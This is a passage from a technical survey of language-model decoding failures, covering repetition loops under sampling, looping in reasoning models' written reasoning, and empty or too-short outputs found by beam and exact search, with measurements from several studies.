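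A loop is inescapable only if top-p keeps just the loop token at every position. Suppose this holds for six of the seven tokens, but the other has a probability of 0.85 and its strongest rival has 0.06. Top-p then keeps both, and rescaling raises the loop token's probability to 0.85/0.91, or 0.934. The probability of ten more copies is 51%, and of a hundred more, 0.1%. But if self-reinforcement raises 0.85 to 0.9 before the model leaves the loop, top-p removes the rival and the model can no longer leave.

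Applying a low temperature before top-p lets the repeated token exclude all alternatives at a lower probability (section on test settings). At a temperature of 0.7, that threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.82. Some repetition penalties can make an alternative available again (section on remedies).

### Measurements on eleven models

Chen and Wang tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each on 150 phrases, including English and Chinese sentences, lines of dialogue and code, repeated up to 200 times. They counted a phrase as locked if every position stayed locked through the last ten copies. Under top-p, 1,568 of the 1,650 phrases across the eleven models were locked.

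The typical token passed the top-p threshold after a single copy, but sampling can still leave the loop if even one token is below the threshold. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies for every position to pass the threshold in half of the sentences.

Because the researchers supplied the copies, these figures show what happens if a loop gets that far. Chen and Wang also calculated the average probability that a model given only three copies would stay in the loop to the end of the test. For five of the models, they counted loops in 360 texts per model, generated from the structured prompts described earlier.

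| Model | Phrases locked at the end | Probability of getting there from three copies | Generated texts with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 0.1% | 4 of 360 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 11% | 58 of 360 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 37% | 75 of 360 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 47% | 121 of 360 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70% | 90 of 360 |

The share of locked phrases differs little between these models, although Phi-4-mini looped about 30 times as often as Gemma-2-9B. The probability of staying in a loop after three copies matches the loop counts much better. The comparison is rough, because the counts also depend on how often loops start, and the sampling settings differed slightly.

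A loop can also last to the length limit without locking. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, no position can lock, yet 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured texts and 40 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until the 3,000-token limit. With the default settings, which include truncation, the counts were 59 and 54. Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 reduced the counts to 24 and 0. In this test, the low temperature therefore did more to sustain loops than truncation did.

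Loops can continue even under pure sampling because the chance of leaving them can be very small. After 200 copies of a phrase, the typical chance of leaving the loop during the next copy ranged from about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B to 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. A 24-token phrase fits into a 3,000-token limit 125 times. If the chance of leaving stayed at 1 in 10 per copy, the loop would last all 125 copies about once in 500,000 runs. At 1 in 6,300, it would last in 98% of runs, even though any sampled token could have ended it.

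## Loops in the written reasoning of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. Looping had become less severe as training data improved and models grew, but Pipis and colleagues report that it returned with these models. They attribute it mainly to errors in learning, which cause the model to assign too little probability to the step that would advance its reasoning.

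### What the model writes before it answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained one such model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It prompted an early version, R1-Zero, to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training made the attempts with a correct, properly formatted answer more likely. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

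The responses grew longer during training. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred at first and became common only after about 8,000 steps.

Longer texts have more chances to start looping. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and later 65,536. Under the assumptions of the example in the section on test settings, 26% of texts would be looping by token 3,000 and 96% by token 32,768.

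The content of the reasoning also matters, because normal steps such as checking a result, restating the problem and starting again return the text to points it has already covered. Pipis and colleagues call these steps cyclic actions.

### Developers' advice against greedy decoding

DeepSeek recommends running R1 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Qwen's *Quickstart* guide to Qwen3 warns against greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it "can lead to performance degradation and endless repetitions". For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hosting company Together AI passes on a recommendation that amounts to pure sampling.

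| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, in DeepSeek's own tests | 0.6 | 0.95 | not stated | not stated |
| Qwen3, reasoning mode | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3, reasoning switched off | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | not stated | not stated |

Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026).

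Greedy decoding also distorts reasoning benchmark scores, which then partly reflect how often a model loops. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding increased repetition and made results vary a lot between versions of the model saved during training, so it samples 4 to 64 responses per question and reports the average accuracy. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) used greedy decoding for its main results because they are easier to reproduce. When the researchers switched to DeepSeek's settings, both their model and the comparison model scored higher, mainly because fewer responses repeated themselves.

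### Loop rates on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted loops with the 30-token rule described earlier. Developers trained most of the models by distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a teacher model.

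| Model | Teacher | Loop rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | none listed | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | 45% |

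Within each family of students, the larger models looped less, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, the 20 responses to a problem should be nearly identical, so each rate is based on little more than 60 independent observations. The margin of error for a rate of 30% is then about 12 percentage points. The gap between 76% and 37% is much larger than that, but the rates for the two Phi-4 models are too close to distinguish.

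The strict rule is needed to avoid counting legitimate repetition as looping. When Pipis and colleagues required only ten copies of a 10-token run, QwQ-32B's measured looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that legitimately used the same formula many times.

Most models looped more often on harder problems. For each model, the researchers took the five problems it solved most often at temperature 0.8 and the five it solved least often from each of the four 15-problem exams. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

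The two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems because they solved more of them and, after presenting the answer, often kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." A tester should therefore record whether a loop began before or after the model found its answer.

Pipis and colleagues repeated the test with two of the model families on 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Smaller models again looped more, and student models looped more than their teacher.

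A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of responses and its teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. This comparison alone proves only that the two models' probabilities differ. It does not explain why learning errors should favour loops over other mistakes, but the paper proposes two reasons.

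### When the useful step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher writes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates a known fact with probability $p$. Restating is easy to learn, but the student can't tell which of $n$ equally likely steps is the correct one for the current problem.

The student must then use the same probabilities every time. Write $q_0$ for its probability of restating and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for its probabilities of the possible next steps. Its average training loss is:

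$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1. Under that condition, the loss is lowest when each one equals the frequency of that step in the training data:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p$ = 0.3 and $n$ = 5, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7. The student gives each of the five candidates a probability of 0.14 and restating the fact 0.30. Greedy decoding would take the correct step with the teacher's probabilities, but it restates the fact with the student's. Afterwards the student is in much the same position, so it restates the fact again. Three candidates are enough to cause this, because each then gets 0.23.

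The student's probability for restating is exactly right, and its only error is in how it divides the other 0.7. Pipis and colleagues call the resulting tendency to take the easy step "risk aversion".

One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses seems to show this. The task was to split twelve letters into six pairs, sort each pair into a two-letter word, and find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the pairings correctly, then restated over and over that each word is its two letters in order.

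The researchers cut the response where the final loop began and had both models continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 look for ideas that would help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such ideas in 34 of the teacher's continuations but only 1 of the student's.

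### The star-graph experiment

Nobody can list every possible next step in real reasoning and its correct probability, so Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task where both are known. A start node leads to a central node, the root, from which five separate paths branch out. The model receives a list of the connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write a walk from the start to the goal.

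In the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at every node and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The root is the only place with several ways forward, and models have great difficulty learning which one leads to the goal. This choice matches the calculation above, with $p$ = 0.3 and $n$ = 5.

When the goal was four steps from the root, greedy decoding mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. When the goal was two steps away, the model learned to choose the right path, loops almost vanished and accuracy was nearly perfect. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between existing models, because only the difficulty of the task changed.

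The researchers also replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that loop between the start and the root. The probability of jumping back approached 1 as a loop continued, which resembles the self-reinforcement described in the previous section. They later retrained the models in these artificial experiments to correct a technical error, so the figures differ in earlier versions of the paper.

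### Errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training walk follows a randomly selected path, one of the five, to its end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the start and repeats the process. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2.

The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and its top choice of path stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the root. Under greedy decoding, a tiny preference is enough to make the model pick the same wrong path every time. The model visited its most-used path 11.8 times on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases.

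The second most probable path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes that path, so the repetition can't be explained only by the model copying its earlier choices. When the researchers changed the training walks to favour paths not yet visited, greedy decoding never revisited a path and always found the goal.

The two mechanisms can combine. In another version with ten paths, the teacher chooses the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After the student has tried a wrong path, it can recognise that path and correctly give it the teacher's probability of 0.125. If it can't tell the other nine apart, it splits the remaining 0.875 equally among them, so each gets about 0.097. Greedy decoding then chooses the tried path again because it has the highest probability, even though it is the only path the student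 could know is wrong. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping they observed in that version.

On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an algebra mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. When QwQ-32B took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five greedy attempts.

Later in the same response, the student entered a second loop, and the teacher, continuing from that point, also looped in all five attempts. Apparently, even a model that rarely loops can do so when its context contains enough confused text. Learning errors in the student may therefore start a loop, and the confused text they produce may help sustain it.

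### Why a higher temperature leaves responses too long

The example with $p$ = 0.3 and $n$ = 5 shows how temperature breaks loops. The table assumes that the student's probabilities stay the same no matter how often it restates the fact.

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Restates it ten times in a row | Takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 35% | 2% |
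| 0.5 | 48% | 0.06% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% | 14% |

At a temperature of 1, long loops practically disappear, but the student still takes the correct step only 14% of the time. If every other choice eventually leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average, while the teacher needs 1.4.

The star-graph results follow this pattern. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's responses at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect model's (67.4 against 24.6 tokens). The trained model found the goal within the length limit in 72% of cases, while a perfect model would nearly always find it.

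In the version with small, persistent errors, the model's responses at temperature 1 were about as long as the teacher's. Accuracy rose from 44% with greedy decoding to about 99% with sampling. Raising the temperature is therefore an adequate fix when the learning errors are small but only a stopgap when they are large. The OpenThinker3 models appear to have large errors, because they still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B at temperatures where looping had largely stopped.

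### Meaning repeats before wording

Duan and colleagues examined what happens just before a reasoning model starts to repeat whole sentences. They averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over each sentence, then used these averages to sort the sentences of a response into 200 groups. Sentences with similar content tend to land in the same group. For example, "Maybe I should check the second case again" and "Wait, the second case needs another look" would probably be grouped together.

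In the analysed loops, the text began to cycle through the same few groups of sentences while its wording still varied, and exact repetition came later. Sentences in these groups mostly expressed doubt or a wish to try again, with words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, such words were unusually frequent shortly before a loop and received more of the model's attention.

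Duan and colleagues conclude that loops begin when the model can't find a way forward but doesn't stop. They also argue that attention to these words drives the loop. The timing is consistent with this, but the extra attention could equally result from the model being stuck.

Other evidence supports this order, in which paraphrase comes before exact repetition. In the problem about letter pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B first restated the same fact in different words and later repeated one sentence exactly. Gemma 4's doom looping, described earlier, also sometimes became an exact loop.

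A rule that counts exact copies therefore marks the failure as starting later than it does. The correct early warnings described above came an average of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition, depending on the model. If a response reaches the length limit before exact repetition begins, the rule misses the failure.

*DTS* (2025), which proposes a decoding method for reasoning models, avoids this problem by counting every response that reaches the limit as repetitive. But that mislabels long reasoning that was still making progress, like most of Qwen3-4B's truncated responses in the section on test settings.

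Qwen describes a way to stop the reasoning after a set number of tokens, add a sentence about limited time, and have the model answer immediately. A model that was looping can then give an ordinary-looking answer, so a test for loops has to examine the reasoning separately.

### Does size matter?

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how often it looped, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. They tested models on LoopBench, their set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, with a temperature of 0.6 and a mild repetition penalty for the open models. They counted repeated sentences and repeated digits separately.

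| Model | Repeated sentences | Repeated digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Within both families, larger models repeated sentences less often, which agrees with the results of Pipis and colleagues. In Qwen3, however, digit loops became more common with size, so the total barely changed. Digit loops also occur in models without reasoning training, typically during long calculations whose correct digits already repeat.

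But training makes a larger difference than size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later DeepSeek student model, looped on only 15.4% of the problems, far less than the older 32B student. Models without reasoning training repeated sentences in at most 2.9% of responses, which fits the idea that learning to backtrack and restate makes such loops more likely.

### Larger and closed models

Duan and colleagues also tested closed models, which are available only through a company's service. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the LoopBench problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Nearly all of these loops were digit loops, and each model repeated sentences on only about 2 of the 700 problems. Neither model looped on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 or on 200 graduate-level questions.

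These tests used each service's default settings, so they don't show what greedy decoding would do. Both models date from 2025, and their rates may not apply to newer ones. The AIME results of Pipis and colleagues come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) provides some evidence about larger open models, but from long-form writing rather than reasoning. It tested eight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on texts of about 16,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, between 95% and 100% of the texts looped, depending on the truncation method. Loops were rare in a separate writing test where six models could stop by themselves. Large models can therefore loop even at a temperature that usually prevents loops in reasoning, at least when the text has to be very long.

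This evidence does not show whether the strongest current reasoning models would loop under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop, regardless of its size. A test of a stronger model should therefore include problems which that model often fails, since a low loop rate on problems it usually solves would be weak evidence against the conjecture.

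## Measuring text that ends too early

Testers usually measure text length to detect early termination. But the average can hide the worst cases, and a short text is not always bad.

### Length ratio and empty rate

The length ratio is the length of the output divided by the length of a human reference. A tester can average the ratios of the individual texts, or divide the total output length by the total reference length, which gives long texts more weight. The empty rate is the share of outputs that contain only the end token.

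A mean length ratio near 1 does not show that the lengths are right. Here are three invented systems with 100 texts each:

| Length ratios of the 100 texts | Mean ratio | Mean absolute error | Empty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 texts at 0.8, 50 at 1.2 | 1.00 | 20% | 0% |
| 90 texts at 1.1, 10 empty | 0.99 | 19% | 10% |
| 89 texts at 1.0, 10 empty, one loop at 11 | 1.00 | 20% | 10% |

In the last system, a single looping text cancels out ten empty ones. Wiher and colleagues report the signed error alongside the mean absolute error, which counts errors in both directions as positive, so they can't cancel out. The mean absolute error shows that lengths are off in all three systems, but not which systems produce empty outputs. A histogram of the ratios shows this, because the second and third systems have a separate peak at zero.

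The histogram needs a human baseline too. In translation, the tester can divide the length of each output and each human translation by the length of its source text, then plot the two distributions together. In Stahlberg and Byrne's plot, ordinary beam search produced a distribution close to the human one, but with slightly shorter texts.

Applying a cutoff to the histogram gives a failure rate. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a test of translation between English and five African languages, counts an output as too short if it is under 70% of the reference length and too long if it is over 143% (1/0.7).

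Findings about text length in one task may not hold in another. Wiher and colleagues found that beam search produced rather short stories and greedy decoding produced extremely long ones, but in translation nearly every decoding method came close to the reference length.

### The probability of ending at once

A model can assign high probability to an empty output without producing one. The log-probability of the empty output is the log-probability of the end token at the first position. The tester can read this value after running the model once on the prompt, without any decoding.

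Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured early termination in four translation models. They also translated 200 sentences with each model, using beam search of width 512.

| Translation | Length ratio | Empty rate | Log-probability of ending at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.26 | 52.5% | −9.41 |
| English to German | 0.31 | about 52% | −9.65 |
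| Japanese to Chinese | 0.77 | 3.0% | −11.78 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.78 | 1.0% | −11.97 |

A log-probability of −9.41 is a probability of about 1 in 12,000, so pure sampling would hardly ever produce an empty translation from German. Yet this very wide beam search produced one for more than half of the sentences.

The length ratio is still useful because the empty rate doesn't count outputs that are too short but not empty. Only 3% of the Japanese–Chinese model's outputs were empty, for example, but the others averaged only about 80% of the reference length.

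The log-probability of ending at once has to be compared with the score of a complete text. The German–English model gave human translations an average log-probability of −0.51 per token. At that rate, a 10-token translation scores −5.1, which is higher than the empty output's −9.41, but a 20-token translation scores −10.2, which is lower.

The statistic can mislead without this comparison. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found that a Chinese–English model gave the empty output less probability as the source sentence got longer. But the empty output was more often the most probable output for long sentences, because the probability of each complete translation fell faster.

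### Widening the beam

Early termination can come from a search error, in which the decoder misses a more probable complete text, or from a model error, in which the model gives the short text a higher probability than a good one. To tell them apart, the tester decodes the same prompts with increasingly wide beams and records the log-probability, length and quality of the outputs. If search errors are the cause, a wider beam should find longer and better texts. If the outputs become more probable but shorter and worse, the cause is model error.

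Suppose a model translates the German greeting "Guten Morgen". At the first position, it gives "Good" a probability of 0.6 and the end token 0.2. After "Good", it gives "morning" 0.5 and "day" 0.3. After "Good morning", it gives the end token 0.6 and an exclamation mark 0.4.

Greedy decoding returns "Good morning", with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. Beam search with a width of 2 also keeps the empty output, and returns it because its probability is 0.20. The wider beam corrects greedy decoding's search error, but this exposes a model error, since the model assigns the empty output a higher probability than "Good morning".

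Translation researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne widened the beam from 10 to 30 on about half of their test sentences, the length ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.98 and BLEU fell from 37.0 to 36.7. Both drops are small, but their direction suggests a model error.

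In open-ended text, widening the beam can replace repetition with early termination. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 Large continued a passage with repetition at a beam width of 32, but at widths of 64 and more, both it and the larger GPT-2 XL stopped immediately. A test at a single width would have found only one of these failures.

Even a wide beam often misses the mode, so finding it with certainty requires an exact search. In Stahlberg and Byrne's main test, widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search ten times slower but reduced the share of sentences with a search error only from 57.7% to 53.6%.

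### Exact search, step by step

Stahlberg and Byrne combined beam search with depth-first search, which follows one partial text as far as possible before it tries the next. It works as follows:

1. Run ordinary beam search. The log-probability of its output is the first bound, since the mode must score at least as high.
2. Start from the empty text and add the end token. If this complete text scores above the bound, store it and raise the bound to its score.
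3. Add every other token in the vocabulary in turn, and drop each partial text that scores below the bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each partial text that remains.
5. When no partial texts remain, the best complete text found so far is the mode.

Dropping a partial text in step 3 is safe because adding a token always lowers a text's probability. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so each new token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1. If a partial text is already less probable than a complete one, every continuation of the partial text will be too.

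In the greeting example, suppose the first bound is 0.18, the probability of "Good morning". The empty output, which is just the end token, raises the bound to 0.20. "Good" has a probability of 0.60, which is above the bound, so the search continues from there. "Good day" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is below the bound, so the search drops it and every longer text that begins with those words.

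The partial text "Good morning" has a probability of 0.30, but ending there gives 0.18 and adding an exclamation mark gives 0.12, both below the empty output's 0.20. All other partial texts are also below 0.20, so the empty output is the mode. Trying the end token first saves time, because finding a high bound early rules out more partial texts.

The argument in step 3 fails if the score rewards length, as it does under length normalisation, a common remedy for short outputs. The search then needs a separate bound for each length.

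### What exact search found in 2019

Stahlberg and Byrne applied this search to 2,169 English sentences and a model that translated them into German.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Search errors | Empty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search never returned an empty output here, so it made a search error on every sentence whose mode was empty. These errors, each of which prevented an empty output, make up about nine tenths of its search errors (51.8 of 57.7 percentage points).

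For almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens, the most likely output was empty. This helps explain why exact search had a length ratio of only 0.06 although nearly half of its outputs contained text. The empty rate therefore depends on how many long sentences the test includes, so testers should report it separately for short and long inputs.

The problem also occurred in other network designs. Exact search returned an empty translation for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network and 41.2% with a convolutional one. The rate was 25.8% for a larger version of the main model, which also translated better than the main model when both used beam search.

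Stahlberg and Byrne then excluded all translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. This restriction made the search much slower, so they could complete it for only 73% of the sentences. Many of the translations were still just 30% to 50% as long as the source. The empty outputs were therefore an extreme case of the model's general bias towards short texts.

In a further test on 48% of the sentences, they fixed the length of the translation. With the length that beam search had chosen, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. With the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. The most probable text of a suitable length was therefore a good translation. The model's probabilities were a poor guide for choosing between texts of different lengths, for reasons that the next section explains.

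### Exact search on larger models

Yoshida and colleagues reduced the memory that the search needs and applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B that were trained to follow instructions.

The empty rate understates the problem in these models. For another 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", which is as useless as an empty output. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. Such outputs can have a normal length ratio, so a tester has to read some of the modes as well as measure their length.

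### Measurements on newer models

Few published tests of this kind cover current models. The 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 appear to be the largest that anyone has searched exactly, and wide-beam tests of translation by large language models are hard to find, so it is unclear how often a current model's most likely output is empty.

Translation services mostly use beam widths of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested widths of up to 7 with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and found that about half of 124 target languages benefited from the widest beam. These widths are far below those at which the older models collapsed, so this finding does not contradict the earlier results.

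*Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) also measured length under ordinary decoding. In that study, 48% of the translations from mT5-small, a small older model, were too short. Large language models given a few example translations in the prompt made almost no length errors at a temperature of 0.1.

In *AFRIDOC-MT*, empty outputs were rare when models translated ten sentences at a time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produced them slightly more often for Yorùbá and Zulu, but in under 10% of cases. One open model often wrote too little after fine-tuning on single sentences. This suggests that a test should use inputs as long as those the model will receive in practice.

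Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, had seven open models from 2024 translate a Chinese novel into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Most translated much worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, partly because they left out sentences or added new ones. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM-9B wrote a summary instead of a translation. Qwen2.5-72B was much more stable.

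Early termination can be severe in diffusion language models, whose output length must be fixed in advance. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *Rainbow Padding* that setting a longer length made such a model's answers shorter. With the length set to 1,024 tokens, a version of LLaDA with standard training averaged 1.4 tokens per answer on mathematics problems and solved 0.9% of them. After a change to its training, it averaged 286 tokens and solved 34.3%.

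A test of a diffusion model should therefore cover several length settings. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) studied another diffusion model and found that 20% of outputs had an end token before position 128 when the decoder did nothing to prevent it.

### Telling an early end from a brief answer

Most user requests come without a reference answer, and a short reply may be complete. For example, "Paris" fully answers "What is the capital of France?" The tester should find out why an answer ended before judging whether it is too short.

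Many services report a finish reason with each output. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a translation system that uses this reason to distinguish three failures: the text reached the length limit, a content filter stopped it, or the model finished normally but wrote nothing. Only the last is early termination by the model.

The same distinction applies to reasoning. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) found that cutting off the reasoning exactly at a token budget often left no answer or a wrong one. Having the model stop slightly earlier and conclude gave better results. Both endings were imposed on the model, so these results do not show how often models end their reasoning too soon on their own.

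Refusals also need their own category, because forcing a model to write more after it refuses might only produce a longer refusal. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models follow length instructions, describes models that decline to write a long text, or that call the task impractical and offer an outline instead.

For translation, testers can compare the output's length with that of the source text instead of a reference. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) flags a translation for manual inspection if its length is less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times that of the source. The normal range for this ratio depends on the two languages, so testers should first measure it on human translations.

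Yu's system rejects translations automatically, so its rule is much more cautious. For sources with at least four paragraphs and 400 characters, it rejects a translation only if fewer than 70% of the paragraphs remain and the character count is below 15% of the source's. A translation with six of ten paragraphs and 55% of the characters would pass. Yu checked the rule on a few hand-written cases, which do not show how often it fails in practice.

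Length ratios also miss small omissions. If a translation lacks the last of 20 sentences, the ratio is still about 0.95. *Enhancing Document-level Translation of Large Language Model via Translation Mixed-instructions* (2024) put numbered markers between the sentences of the source and had the model copy them into its translation. Between 94% and 98% of the translated documents were complete. Most of the others lacked one or two sentences at the end, as would happen if the model stopped early.

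Without markers, software can match each source sentence to the part of the translation closest in meaning, as Wang and colleagues did. When they tested their method by deleting 10% of the sentences from translations, it reported 5.8% of sentences as unmatched, compared with 0.7% in the unaltered translations. The method therefore detects missing text but underestimates how much is missing. The unmatched count also includes sentences that the model added, which a tester interested in early termination should count separately.

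Open-ended requests have no source text to compare the answer with. A proper final sentence is weak evidence that the answer is complete. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) points out that an answer can end at a natural boundary and still omit something the user asked for. A more reliable method is to list what the request requires before reading the answer. If a user asks for three causes of a problem and a remedy for each, the list has six items. An answer can cover all six in short phrases, and a page of text that stops after the second cause is still incomplete.

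Some requests, such as one for a short story, have no such list. For these, the tester can block the end token, let the model continue, and ask readers whether the story needed the extra text. Some models will pad any text when forced to continue, so the readers should also judge continuations of stories known to be complete.

Each of these checks needs to be tested on answers whose missing parts are known. *Say Less, Mean Better* describes a method for shortening answers by raising the score of the end token. Under greedy decoding, the shortened answer matches the original up to the point where it stops. A tester can use this method to cut complete answers short, then count how many of the shortened answers the check catches and how many of the originals it wrongly flags.

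## Why the most probable output is often short or empty

Every additional token lowers a text's probability, and the empty output contains only the end token. If a model gives each token of a translation a probability of 0.6, a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000, and a 40-token translation has a probability of about 1 in 750 million. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more probable than either.

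This arithmetic doesn't explain why the end token has a probability as high as 1 in 10,000 at the first position. If that probability were one in a trillion, both translations would be far more probable than the empty output. Shi and colleagues point out that training should push the probability down, since their training data contained no empty translations. Networks can also keep track of length. In earlier work that they cite, a single unit in a translation network counted the words in the source sentence and then counted the translated words against them.

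### How improbable an early end has to be

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, worked out how small the end token's probability must be. They compared a human translation $y_1, \dots, y_T$ with the same translation cut off before position $t$. The two share their first $t-1$ tokens, so those factors cancel. The complete text is more probable only if:

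$$p(\text{end} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) < \prod_{k=t}^{T} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

In the example above, the end token's probability must be below 1 in 750 million when 40 tokens remain, but only below 0.6 when one remains. It therefore has to vary far more than the probabilities of other tokens, although the network computes it in the same way.

Training only weakly penalises a small end-token probability at the first position. Reducing that probability from 1 in 10,000 to zero lowers the loss for the sentence by only about 0.0001, while the 20 tokens of the translation contribute about 10 to the loss.

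Kulikov and colleagues measured how often the condition fails and called this the oversmoothing rate. In existing translation systems, stopping early was more probable than finishing the human translation at 34% to 56% of positions, depending on the system. The ideal rate is above zero because a few of the shortened texts are acceptable sentences.

They then trained the models further with an added loss that penalises such failures. The failure rate fell from 34% to 3% in the best system and from 56% to 17% in the worst, while perplexity hardly changed. Models that predict human text equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much probability they give to stopping early. With a strong penalty, output length stayed nearly constant as the beam widened. Wide beams still reduced translation quality, though by less, so early end tokens explain only part of the decline.

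### Why a later step cannot correct the mistake

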